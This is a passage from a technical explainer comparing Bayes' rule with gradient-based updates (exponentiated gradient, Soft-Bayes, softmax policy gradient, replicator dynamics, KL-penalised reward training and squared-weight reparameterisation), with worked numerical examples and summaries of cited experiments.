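At the low rate, EG is very close to the last row. For a small number x, e^x is approximately 1 + x, and with this approximation the EG update becomes

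new weight ≈ (1 − η) × old weight + η × Bayesian posterior weight

So a small EG step on the mixture loss moves towards the Bayesian posterior, but it raises A's weight more than three times as much as a small tempered Bayesian step does. The tempered step multiplies the odds by 9^0.01, so 100 such steps on the same observation give exactly the Bayesian posterior, 0.083. One hundred EG steps on that observation, with the gradient recalculated each time, take A to about 0.39, and further steps take it towards 1. This happens because each EG step moves towards the posterior computed from the current weights, which rises as A's weight rises.

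EG also fails the log-odds test. Bayes' rule raises A's log odds by 2.197 whatever the starting weights, whereas EG at learning rate 1 raises them by 0.8 ÷ M. That increase is 7.4 in the running example, 1.6 if A and B start equal, and 0.9 if A starts at 0.99. The two rules agree only when A starts at about 0.33.

### How much of the gap comes from the linearisation

Kivinen and Warmuth warned that the straight-line approximation could be poor for unbounded losses. Log loss is unbounded, and its slope can change greatly within a single update. In the running example, the mixture loss is steep at first because M is only 0.108. It flattens as A gains weight and M rises, but EG uses the initial slope for the whole step.

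To measure the effect of the linearisation, we can minimise KL(new‖old) plus the actual mixture loss instead. At learning rate 1, this gives A a weight of 0.192, so the linearisation accounts for most of the gap between EG's 0.943 and the Bayesian 0.083. The rest arises because the mixture loss is computed on the blended prediction, while the averaged loss scores each hypothesis separately.

An example from Kivinen and Warmuth shows that the problem can get worse over time. A learner has two inputs, fixed at 0 and 1, and must predict an outcome that is always 1/2. The loss is the KL divergence from the outcome to the prediction, treating both as probabilities. If the coefficient on the second input is close to 0, the slope of the loss is so steep that one EG step sends the coefficient almost to 1. The slope there is just as steep in the opposite direction, so the next step sends it back towards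 0, even though a coefficient of 1/2 would have no loss. Kivinen and Warmuth suspected that solving the minimisation problem numerically would work better, but had no results to confirm it.

### Soft-Bayes

Orseau and colleagues avoid the exponential altogether. Their Soft-Bayes algorithm moves the weights a fixed fraction of the way to the posterior:

new weight = (1 − η) × old weight + η × old weight × p ÷ M

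In one round, a hypothesis's weight can rise by at most η. It can lose at most a fraction η of its current value, even if the hypothesis gave zero probability to what happened. A tempered Bayesian update would reduce the weight of such a hypothesis to zero at any positive learning rate.

Orseau and colleagues obtained Soft-Bayes by modifying Prod, an existing algorithm that multiplies weights by linear factors. Kivinen and Warmuth had already published a general form of it, "approximated EG", which avoids computing exponentials and becomes Soft-Bayes when the loss is the mixture loss. In their simulations with squared error, approximated EG performed about as well as EG. On the mixture loss at learning rate 1, however, Soft-Bayes gives a weight of 0.083 and EG gives 0.943.

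They also derived approximated EG from the original trade-off, using the distance

½ × sum of (new weight − old weight)² ÷ old weight

This distance is close to the KL divergence when the change is small. With it, the linearised step on the mixture loss is exactly Soft-Bayes, which at learning rate 1 is Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule is therefore a gradient step on the mixture loss, provided we measure distance this way and not by KL divergence or squared length. The match is exact even when the step is not small.

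Orseau and colleagues give two Bayesian readings of the algorithm. On one, it is Bayes' rule slowed down so that the weight does not concentrate too quickly on one promising hypothesis. On the other, it is ordinary Bayes' rule applied to different hypotheses. Each original hypothesis becomes a "sleepy" one that partly defers to the group and gives the outcome probability

(1 − η) × M + η × p

At a learning rate of 0.01 in the running example, the sleepy version of A assigns the outcome a probability of 0.99 × 0.108 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.1159. Dividing by M and multiplying by the old weight gives 0.01073, as before. This interpretation is exact at every learning rate, but the hypotheses are unusual because their predictions depend on the learner's current weights.

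### How EG and projected descent fail

A theorem by Orseau and colleagues about the alternatives to the slower update shows its benefit most clearly. They measure regret against the best fixed blend of the hypotheses, which is a harder standard than the best single hypothesis. With two hypotheses that start at equal weight, for any learning rate there is a sequence of predictions and outcomes on which EG's regret grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. The same is true of projected gradient descent, whose regret can even be infinite.

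The proof uses two hypotheses, A and B, that always make opposite predictions with complete certainty. For a very low learning rate, it uses a sequence of outcomes in which B is right in every round, and the learner shifts weight to B too slowly. For a higher rate, B is right for the first half of the run, and then A and B are right in alternate rounds.

In a run of 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, EG reduces A's weight to about 0.003 after 50 rounds. A is right in the next round, and EG's loss is about 6. Because M was so small, the update multiplies A's weight by roughly e^30, which leaves B with almost no weight. B is right in the round after that, and the loss is about 25. This time the correction is so large that the loss in the following round is in the billions. A fixed blend with 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B would lose only 56 over the entire run.

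Soft-Bayes at the same rate also loses about 6 when A is first right, but A's weight then rises only to 0.10. Soft-Bayes loses about 0.1 and 2.4 in the next two rounds. Projected gradient descent reduces A's weight to exactly zero during the first half, so its loss is infinite as soon as A is right. Exact Bayes' rule eliminates A after one round, so its loss also becomes infinite when A is first right. Bayes' rule still satisfies its regret guarantee against single hypotheses, because each of them also has an infinite loss.

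This sequence was chosen to make EG do badly, and EG does better when no hypothesis assigns probabilities close to 0 or 1. Orseau and colleagues quote an earlier regret bound for EG of C × √(T ln N ÷ 2), for N hypotheses and T rounds, where C is the largest value of p ÷ M. If two hypotheses keep all their probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, C is at most 9, and the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 530. The Soft-Bayes bound is 2√(TN ln N) + ln N, or about 236, and it needs no limit on p ÷ M. Mixing a little of a uniform prediction into every hypothesis would also make EG safer, but the best available bound then grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

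Soft-Bayes gains robustness but has a weaker guarantee when there are many hypotheses, because its bound grows roughly as √N. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 16,000, which is too large to be useful for most purposes. The bound is much lower if only a few hypotheses are ever the best predictor in a round. With five such hypotheses, a suitable learning rate gives a bound of about 1,200, or 0.12 per round.

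Investors face the same mathematical problem. If someone rebalances their stocks to the same fixed proportions every day, their wealth is multiplied each day by a weighted average of the stocks' returns. If each return replaces p, the logarithm of their final wealth is minus the total mixture loss. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (2026) makes the same point about unbounded gradients for portfolios, and notes that standard methods need extra restrictions, such as limits on returns or a minimum weight for every stock.

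### The best hypothesis or the best blend

Even without extreme predictions, Bayes' rule and descent on the mixture loss can settle on different weights. The reason is visible in the probability that each kind of predictor gives to a whole sequence:

- Bayes' rule: for each hypothesis, multiply its probabilities over all the rounds, then average these products with the prior weights
- a fixed blend: average the hypotheses' probabilities in each round, then multiply these averages over all the rounds

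Bayes' rule averages over hypotheses about the entire sequence. It assumes that one hypothesis on the list produced all the data, so the weights express uncertainty about which one. As the data accumulate, the hypothesis with the largest product of prior and likelihood normally dominates the average. A fixed blend of A and B can instead represent a source that behaves partly like each throughout.

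In the coin example, suppose A gives heads probability 0.9, B gives it 0.1, and 50 of 100 tosses are heads. Starting from equal weights, the Bayesian mixture has a total log loss of 120.4, whatever the order of the tosses. A blend with fixed equal weights loses 69.3. A and B alone also lose 120.4 each, so the Bayesian mixture does no worse than either, which is all it is guaranteed to do.

EG behaves differently because the size of its shifts depends on the current weights. If A has weight 0.9, a head raises A's log odds by 0.98η and a tail lowers them by 4.44η, so equal numbers of heads and tails move the weights back towards an even blend. Under Bayes' rule, a head and a tail shift the log odds by the same 2.197 in opposite directions, so equal numbers of each leave the weights unchanged. EG can find a good blend because its shifts depend on the current weights, which is also why it isn't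 Bayes' rule.

Statisticians make the same distinction when they combine whole models. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, compare Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability, with stacking, which chooses the blend with the best predictive score. With unlimited data, averaging converges to the single model closest to the truth, and stacking to the best blend. In every case that Waxman and colleagues tested, online versions of stacking predicted significantly better than online model averaging. They also warn that a computer can round a model's posterior weight down to zero, after which the weight cannot recover, even if that model is the better one.

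But if one of the models generated the data, the best blend is that model alone, and model averaging is the better choice. Orseau and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Against a single hypothesis with prior weight w, the regret of Soft-Bayes is at most ln(1 ÷ w) ÷ η, and this bound is smallest at the Bayesian rate, η = 1. When it isn't clear which situation applies, one can run Soft-Bayes at rates of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and combine the resulting predictors using Bayes' rule. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds only about 2.6 to the regret of the best predictor.

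### Bayes' rule over blends

A Bayesian who wants the best blend can also treat every possible blend as a hypothesis and place a prior on all of them. Cover's universal portfolio does this. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) describes the algorithm as holding the average of all possible portfolios, weighted by how much wealth each would have earned so far. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) gives a regret bound that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. For two hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the bound is below 10, compared with 236 for Soft-Bayes. But the average runs over a continuous space with as many dimensions as there are free weights, and Orseau and colleagues know of no way to compute it in time proportional to the number of original hypotheses.

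Soft-Bayes comes close to this calculation if its learning rate falls over time. Suppose that A and B gave the first outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that all blends of the two are equally likely beforehand. The expected share of A in the blend then rises from 0.5 to 0.633, and Soft-Bayes at a rate of 1/3 gives exactly the same value. Ordinary Bayes' rule, starting from equal weights, would put A at 0.9. If the same outcome occurs again, the calculation over blends gives 0.720, and Soft-Bayes at a rate of 1/4 gives 0.710.

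Orseau and colleagues show that Soft-Bayes exactly reproduces Laplace's rule of succession in every round when no two hypotheses give positive probability to the same outcome and the learning rate in round t is 1/(t + N), where N is the number of hypotheses. Laplace's rule adds one to the number of times each hypothesis has been right and divides by t + N. This is the Bayesian answer when every blend of the hypotheses is equally likely at the start.

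*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) shows that EG approximates Bayes' rule over blends too, in a sequence prediction problem. Each new symbol depends on one of the last few symbols, and a hidden set of proportions determines how often each position is the relevant one. The proportions differ between sequences, so a predictor has to infer them from the sequence itself. The Bayesian answer is the posterior average of the proportions, which has no closed form.

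D'Angelo and Flammarion start from equal proportions and take a single EG step using all the symbols seen so far. To do this, they compute the posterior probability that each position was responsible for each symbol, add these probabilities up over the sequence, and exponentiate the totals. They prove that the resulting predictor is a first-order approximation to the Bayesian one. They also show how a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) could carry out this step exactly with three layers. When they trained such transformers from scratch, the predictions and internal attention patterns closely matched the construction, and deeper transformers performed about as well as several EG steps.

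## Gradient descent on softmax weights

EG multiplies the hypothesis weights directly. A neural network usually produces its probabilities in two stages. It first computes an unconstrained number, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to 1:

weight = e^logit ÷ (sum of e^logit over all the options)

Gradient descent changes the logits, and the softmax function converts them to positive weights that sum to one, so the weights need no correction after a step. Bayes' rule adds ln p to each hypothesis's logit, where p is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and softmax again normalizes the weights.

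### The gradient step on the logits

Suppose one hypothesis has weight w and its logit rises by a tiny amount ε. Its weight then rises by ε × w × (1 − w), and every other weight falls by ε × w times its own value. The blended prediction M rises by ε × w × (p − M), so ln M rises by

ε × (w × p ÷ M − w)

The first term in the brackets, w × p ÷ M, is the posterior weight. The mixture loss is −ln M, so a step of gradient descent is

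change in logit = η × (posterior weight − prior weight)

Bayes' rule makes a different change:

change in logit = ln(posterior weight ÷ prior weight)

In the running example, Bayes' rule raises A's weight from 0.01 to 0.083 after the observation, a difference of 0.073. At learning rate 1, gradient descent therefore raises A's logit by 0.073 and lowers B's by the same amount. A's log odds rise by 0.147, compared with 2.197 under Bayes' rule, and its weight reaches only 0.0116.

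For the averaged loss, the same reasoning gives

change in logit = η × w × (averaged loss − the hypothesis's own log loss)

Without the factor w, this would be Bayes' rule at learning rate 1, because the averaged loss is the same for every hypothesis and cancels in the rescaling. With the factor, A's log odds rise by only 0.044. The size of the shift also depends on the starting weights, so both gradient steps fail the log-odds test:

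| A's starting weight | Bayes' rule | Gradient step, mixture loss | Gradient step, averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.197 | 0.147 | 0.044 |
| 0.25 | 2.197 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 0.50 | 2.197 | 0.800 | 1.099 |
| 0.99 | 2.197 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

Raising the learning rate can make the gradient descent update match Bayes' rule for only one observation. On the mixture loss, the rate would have to be 15 for the first observation and 3 for the second, if both have the same outcome.

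### Why small weights grow slowly

The factor w appears for both losses. In general, if g is the gradient with respect to a hypothesis's weight w, the gradient with respect to its logit is w × (g − the weighted average of g). EG subtracts η × g from each logit, so gradient descent on logits is EG with each step scaled by the hypothesis's weight. In the running example, with the mixture loss and a learning rate of 1, this scaling turns EG's large overshoot into a large undershoot.

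The effect is worst for hypotheses that start with little weight. If the same outcome keeps occurring, A overtakes B after 3 observations under Bayes' rule, after 11 gradient steps on the mixture loss, and after 27 on the averaged loss. If A starts at odds of one to a million, Bayes' rule needs 7 observations, while gradient descent at learning rate 1 needs about 62,500 steps on the mixture loss and about 228,000 on the averaged loss. The time A takes to overtake B grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against A under Bayes' rule, but roughly in proportion to those odds under gradient descent.

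The slow start does not occur in an ordinary classifier, where each possible answer has its own logit and we can treat the answers as hypotheses that predict themselves with certainty. The correct answer then has p = 1 and the others have p = 0, so its posterior weight is 1 and its logit rises by η × (1 − w). An answer with a weight of 0.01 gets nearly the largest possible step. The gradient still contains the factor w, but p ÷ M is 1/w and cancels it. The slow start is a problem when several hypotheses give the outcome some probability, or when the learner receives a score for each option instead of being told the correct answer.

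### The replicator equation

In evolutionary theory, the version without the extra factor describes a large population of several types that reproduce at different rates, with no mutation. In its discrete form, each type's share is multiplied by its fitness (its average number of descendants) and divided by the population's mean fitness. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, points out that this is Bayes' rule if the types are hypotheses and the fitness of each is the probability it gave to the observation. Without mutation, an extinct type cannot return, just as a hypothesis with zero weight stays at zero.

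Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, sets out the same correspondence and extends it to continuous time, where the replicator equation is

rate of change of a share = share × (its fitness − mean fitness)

If the fitness values are constant, each type's share after time t is its starting share times e^(fitness × t), rescaled. With ln p as the fitness, one unit of time gives exactly the Bayesian posterior, and other times give tempered posteriors with learning rate t. Each type's logit rises at a rate equal to its fitness. Gradient descent in very small steps would multiply that rate by the type's share.

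The correspondence is mathematical. Shalizi notes that Bayes' rule is an especially simple case of selection, because the probability a hypothesis gives to an observation does not depend on how many others believe the hypothesis. In biology and game theory, the fitness of a type or the value of a strategy often depends on the rest of the population.

Fitness that comes from payoffs may not be interpretable as evidence. Suppose strategy A always earns 2 and strategy B always earns 1, whatever the opponent does. If these payoffs were log probabilities of the opponent's moves, even after adding a constant for each move, every move would have to be e times as probable under A as under B. This is impossible, since both sets of probabilities must sum to 1. One action dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance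 in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) proves that for a player with two actions, the Bayesian reading exists only when neither action dominates the other. With more actions, the reading can fail even if no action dominates another.

### Removing the extra factor

In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) studied the extra factor in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. The standard method, softmax policy gradient, trains a policy, which is a rule that gives each action a probability. It changes each action's logit by η × its probability × (its reward − the average reward). This is the averaged-loss update with rewards in place of losses.

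Hennes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of matching pennies in which the learner wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Over 100 rounds, always playing tails would earn 20. Hedge with a high learning rate earns about the same, because it wins about 40 rounds, loses about 40 while its preference for heads wears off, and wins the last 20. Softmax policy gradient adapts more slowly because tails has a very low probability when the opponent switches. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, even with the best learning rate for each length of game. When they added a third action that always loses, softmax policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant.

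Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) fixes this by dropping the probability from the update. In a network, this means following the gradient of the logits instead of the gradient of the probabilities, which changes one line of the program. NeuRD is identical to Hedge if every logit is a separate parameter. The match is no longer exact in a network, because changing a parameter to raise one logit usually moves others too. NeuRD amounts to using a natural gradient at the softmax output only.

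Hennes and colleagues compared the two methods on two simplified poker games and a bidding card game, using small networks with 40 random initialisations. To make adaptation harder, they reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 updates. In all three games, NeuRD learned faster and ended closer to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. These tests favour fast recovery by design, but slow recovery can also be a problem when rewards stay fixed. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a simulation of this case, in which a badly initialised policy spent about 8 million iterations near an inferior action.

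The extra factor does help when the learner sees the reward only for the action it tried. To estimate the rewards of all actions without bias, the learner must divide each observed reward by the probability of trying that action. An action with probability 0.01 therefore gets an estimate of 100 times its reward whenever the learner tries it. Softmax policy gradient multiplies by the same probability, which cancels the division. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that NeuRD lacks this cancellation and so has noisier updates. They propose capping the estimates as a compromise between the two methods.

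### Reward training as inference

Developers of language models use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. In the common recipe, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the rewards. Training then increases

expected reward − β × KL(new model‖starting model)

where the number β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. This is the minimisation problem behind Hedge, with costs equal to minus the rewards and a learning rate of 1/β. Its solution is

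new probability = starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β), rescaled

Here the options are whole texts. Suppose a model gives probability 0.01 to an answer with reward 1 and probability 0.99 to an answer with reward 0. The best policy gives the first answer probability 0.027 when β = 1 and 0.996 when β = 0.1. Without any penalty, the best policy would produce only texts with the highest reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this solution as a posterior. The starting model is the prior, and with β = 1 the evidence is an imagined event whose probability, given a text, is e^reward. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the solution is the starting model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Rewards must be zero or less, since a probability cannot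 exceed 1. If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from all of them meets this condition without changing the solution.

This avoids the problem with dominant strategies because only one event needs probability e^reward, and its complement has the remaining probability. But the event is a device for turning preferences into a likelihood. The resulting distribution is a target for what the model writes, and its probabilities are not beliefs about which text is true. The scale of the reward is also a choice, as with the Gibbs posteriors of Bissiri and colleagues, so β determines how strongly the "evidence" counts.

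### When training reaches the posterior

The formula describes the best possible policy. Whether a finite amount of training reaches it depends on the update and the network. Korbak and colleagues note that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions the network can represent. Training can then at best find the representable distribution with the lowest KL(model‖posterior).

If each text had its own logit and the update followed the replicator equation, the policy would be exactly a tempered posterior at every moment. Without a penalty, the policy at time t is proportional to the starting policy times e^(reward × t). It equals the posterior at t = 1/β and then moves past it, so stopping at that time would replace the penalty. With the penalty, the policy approaches the posterior gradually, covering 95% of the distance in log odds by time 3/β.

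Ordinary gradient descent on the logits does not follow this path when there are three or more options. Suppose three texts start with probabilities 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39 and have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Every posterior of the form above increases the odds of the first text against the second. Without a penalty, gradient descent initially raises the logit of the first at a rate of 0.0045 and that of the second at a rate of 0.21. The odds of the first against the second therefore fall, so no value of β describes the policy at this stage. The first text's probability also falls at first, even though it has the highest reward.

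*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this effect a "gravity well", which can arise when the best action does not receive the largest update. The delay can be far longer in tasks with many successive decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs tasks in which the best action's logit keeps falling early in training. In the simulation that took 8 million iterations, a bonus for keeping the policy spread out made convergence much faster. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform starting policy.

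In practice, developers often stop training when the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with this kind of early stopping, but says it is doubtful that the formal result about Bayesian inference extends to it. The calculation above supports that doubt for ordinary gradient descent, but not for the replicator equation with fixed rewards.

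Measurements taken throughout training could help settle how closely it follows a series of tempered posteriors. Korbak and colleagues cite an experiment in which the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and they say that the Bayesian view does not yet explain this. A normal distribution of rewards under the starting model would partly explain it. If that distribution has standard deviation s, a tempered posterior at KL divergence D has an average reward s × √(2D) above the starting average, so a series of tempered posteriors would produce the observed pattern. The match is weak evidence that training follows such a series, because the average reward reveals little about how the probabilities of individual texts have changed.

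### Selection among fixed policies

Some researchers think of a language model as a mixture of characters or policies, and of later training as selecting among them. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple version of this idea and then build language models that behave this way.

In the mathematical version, a model contains several fixed policies, and a softmax function gives each a weight. Training can change only the logits behind the weights. If r is a policy's expected reward on the training tasks and R is the weighted average over all the policies, gradient ascent in very small steps changes each logit at the rate

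weight × (r − R)

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results for any case in which the rewards are not all equal. The first, concentration, is that the weight of every policy with less than the maximum reward tends to zero. The second, amplification, is that if two policies both have the maximum reward but start with different weights, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing. Concentration also follows from earlier work on softmax policy gradients, but they believe amplification is new.

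The proof of amplification uses the quantity v = e^(−logit). The weight and the exponential cancel, so v changes at a rate of −(r − R) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of e^logit over all the policies. For two policies with the same reward, v therefore changes at the same rate, and the difference between their values of v stays constant. Since both values fall, the ratio between them grows, and so does the ratio of the policies' weights.

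Suppose two equally good policies start with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and a bad one has the remaining 0.7. By the time gradient ascent has reduced the bad policy's weight to 0.067, the good ones have weights of about 0.80 and 0.13, so their ratio has risen from 2 to about 6. Bayes' rule would keep the ratio at 2, because equal performance is no evidence for one policy over the other. The replicator equation and the KL-penalised optimum would also keep it at 2.

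Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether, of two equally good policies, the one with less weight eventually disappears. In their model it does, because the changes in the logits add up to zero. As the logits of the inferior policies fall without limit, the logit of at least one of the best policies must rise without limit, and the best policy that started with the most weight stays ahead. Its v tends to zero, while the constant differences in v between the best policies keep v above zero for the others. That policy therefore ends up with all the weight, unless another of the best policies started with the same weight.

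In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same outcome for a model of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method that samples several answers to a question and compares each score with the group's average. Their model also has an extra factor compared with the replicator equation, but GRPO partly offsets it by dividing the scores by their standard deviation. With a perfect checker, the probability of a correct answer takes about ten times as long to reach one half if it starts at 0.0001 instead of 0.01. It would take nearly a hundred times as long under plain gradient ascent, and only twice as long under the replicator equation. If the initial probability is zero, none of these methods can raise it.

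### Alice and Bob

To test selection in a real network, Barzdukas and colleagues started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google. They made two versions of each of 375 school-level multiple-choice science questions, one labelled "Distribution: A" and the other "Distribution: B", and wrote answers to both versions for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name. After training on these 1,500 examples, the model answered as Alice or Bob with about equal probability, whichever label a question had.

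The second stage used GRPO on 480 questions, all with label A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on the name. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. These figures are averages over five runs.

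If selection fully explained the result, accuracy under label A should have doubled, because the probability of Alice doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to using the model's single most likely output, which exaggerates small imbalances between Alice and Bob. In preliminary runs that sampled outputs according to their probabilities, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

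The result held for three other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and for a version that used two different sets of questions in place of the labels. It was less clear-cut when the characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, because after training on label B the model still occasionally answered correctly under label A.

The experiment shows that reward training can select a whole pattern of behaviour, including parts that the reward never tested. It cannot show that ordinary language models are such mixtures, because the first stage of training created the mixture. In an ordinary model, nobody knows the list of policies or their starting weights, and the policies may not be distinct. They also share parameters, so training could change the policies as well as their weights. Barzdukas and colleagues call the construction artificial and say they found it hard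 to remove the labels, names and simple questions all at once.

The Alice and Bob test also does not distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule, Hedge and softmax policy gradient would all select Alice, since she earns rewards under label A and Bob does not. A larger version with six labels and twenty policies does not distinguish them either. Each policy answers under three labels and refuses under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the only policy that answers under all three, and accuracy fell to zero under the other labels.

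A test with equally good policies could separate the methods, and one of the experiments comes close. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and created three policies that answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The examples contained these policies in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. Reward training on questions labelled 2025 favours the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. An update that preserved their ratio would give the 2025 policy at most 75% of the weight, but its weight reached 81%. Amplification predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap is small, and the model's weights on the policies may not have matched the proportions in the examples. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy's weight to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero because none of the three policies answers them.

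## Gradient descent on squared weights

Bayes' rule changes a hypothesis's weight in proportion to the weight itself. Gradient descent on the weights omits this factor of the weight. Gradient descent on logits applies it twice, so unlikely hypotheses grow too slowly. Ordinary gradient descent applies it exactly once if each weight is written as the square of a parameter, w = u², and the gradient steps are taken on u.

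### From subtraction to multiplication

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to u is 2u × g. If the steps are so small that u changes continuously (gradient flow), u changes at the rate −2u × g. Its square changes 2u times as fast, so

rate of change of w = −4 × w × g

Dividing by w shows that ln w changes at the rate −4g. Gradient descent therefore multiplies w by a factor, even though it subtracts from u.

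On the averaged loss, g stays fixed at −ln p, so after time t each weight is its initial value times p^(4t). At t = 1/4 this factor is p, and dividing each weight by the total gives the Bayesian posterior exactly. In the running example, the parameters start at 0.1 and 0.995, the square roots of 0.01 and 0.99. By t = 1/4 they have shrunk to 0.095 and 0.315, whose squares are 0.009 and 0.099. The squares add up to M = 0.108, so A's normalised weight is 0.083. Stopping at another time t and normalising gives the tempered posterior with learning rate 4t.

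With the weights kept summing to 1, the same flow on the mixture loss takes A's weight to about 0.39 by time 1/4. A hundred small EG steps gave the same figure, because writing the weights as squares turns gradient descent into EG.

### Which parameters give which update

Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, give a general condition for matches of this kind. Suppose w is some function q of u. Gradient flow on u changes w at the rate −(slope of q)² × g. Mirror descent with the convex function F, in continuous time, changes w at the rate −g ÷ F″(w), where F″ is the second derivative of F. The two coincide if

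(slope of q)² = 1 ÷ F″(w)

For several weights, the condition has the same form, with matrices of derivatives in place of the single ones. Constant factors only rescale time, which leaves three main cases:

| w as a function of u | Rate of change of w | F, for one weight |
|---|---|---|
| u | −g | w² ÷ 2 |
| u² | −4 × w × g | w × ln w |
| e^u | −w² × g | −ln w |

The last row is the softmax parameterisation before rescaling. Its second factor of w is the one that holds back unlikely hypotheses.

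With only two hypotheses, A and B, no rescaling is necessary. Suppose A's weight is (1 + sin u) ÷ 2 and B has the rest. In one unit of time, gradient flow on the averaged loss then moves u from −1.37 to −0.99, which raises A's weight from 0.01 to 0.083. Amid and Warmuth left open whether a similar formula exists for more hypotheses. Their version for any number of hypotheses keeps the parameters on a sphere of radius 1, so that their squares sum to 1. Game theorists had already used this substitution of squared parameters for weights in the replicator equation.

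### Finite steps

Gradient descent matches Bayes' rule exactly only in continuous time. A single gradient step of size 1/4 multiplies a hypothesis's weight by (1 − log loss ÷ 2)², whereas Bayes' rule multiplies it by e^(−log loss). In the running example, the single step gives A a weight of 0.284. Splitting it into ten smaller steps gives 0.095, and splitting it into a hundred gives 0.084. With any number of steps, the shift in log odds doesn't depend on the starting weights, just as under Bayes' rule, but the single step produces a shift of 3.67 instead of 2.197.

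Gradient descent approximates the Bayesian update less well when losses are larger. A hypothesis that gave the outcome probability 0.01 has a log loss of 4.605, and a single step multiplies its weight by 1.70, while a hypothesis that gave the outcome probability 0.9 has its weight multiplied by 0.90. The worse prediction gains weight because the step moves the parameter being squared past zero, to a value farther from zero than where it started.

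Finite steps are much safer when losses are bounded. Amid and Warmuth (2020) proved regret bounds for squared versions of several multiplicative algorithms in *Winnowing with Gradient Descent*. Their squared version of Hedge takes a gradient step on u and then divides u by its length. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the best of 1,000 hypotheses has a total loss of 1,000, its regret is at most 173, compared with at most 124 for Hedge. They conjecture that a different learning rate would close this gap.

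The squared version of Winnow, an older algorithm that finds the few yes-or-no features that determine a label, has a better guarantee than the original. With three relevant features out of 1,000, it makes at most 98 mistakes, compared with at most 125 for the original. For linear regression with nonnegative inputs, unnormalised EG and its squared version have identical bounds. The proofs measure progress by KL divergence, even though the update comes from squared distance.

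None of these results covers Bayes' rule on log loss. Amid and Warmuth conjecture that the squared version cannot have a regret bound proportional to ln n in that case, because log loss is unbounded.

### The Hadamard experiment

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their entries, which makes them orthogonal. Amid and Warmuth used one with 128 rows, each serving as an example with 128 inputs. The label always equals one particular input, which the learner has to identify. They added the rows one at a time in random order. After each addition, they trained the learner until it fitted all the rows so far, then measured its average squared error over all 128.

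With plain gradient descent, the error fell linearly and was still 1/2 after half of the examples. The rows are orthogonal, as in Kivinen and Warmuth's simulation, and coefficients that start at zero remain a weighted sum of the rows seen so far. The prediction for every unseen row is therefore 0, and its squared error is 1. After 64 rows, the coefficient on the correct input is only 0.5, and the rest of the fit comes from the irrelevant inputs.

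The squared version had solved the task long before that point. Its error, like that of unnormalised EG, was close to zero after a number of examples that grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. Its weights and errors differed slightly from EG's, but the differences were not visible on a graph. Amid and Warmuth found a similar contrast with a table of random 1s and −1s.

A Bayesian with one hypothesis per input would also learn this quickly. Each new row typically rules out about half of the remaining inputs, so about seven rows are enough to find one input among 128.

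### A small two-layer network

The squared model is a neural network with one hidden unit per input. Each input x is multiplied by a weight u on the way to its hidden unit and by u again on the way to the output, so it contributes u² × x. Researchers call this a diagonal linear network, because its matrix of input weights is zero off the diagonal. If the two weights on a path start equal, their gradients are equal, so they stay equal. In Amid and Warmuth's experiments, random starting values worked about as well.

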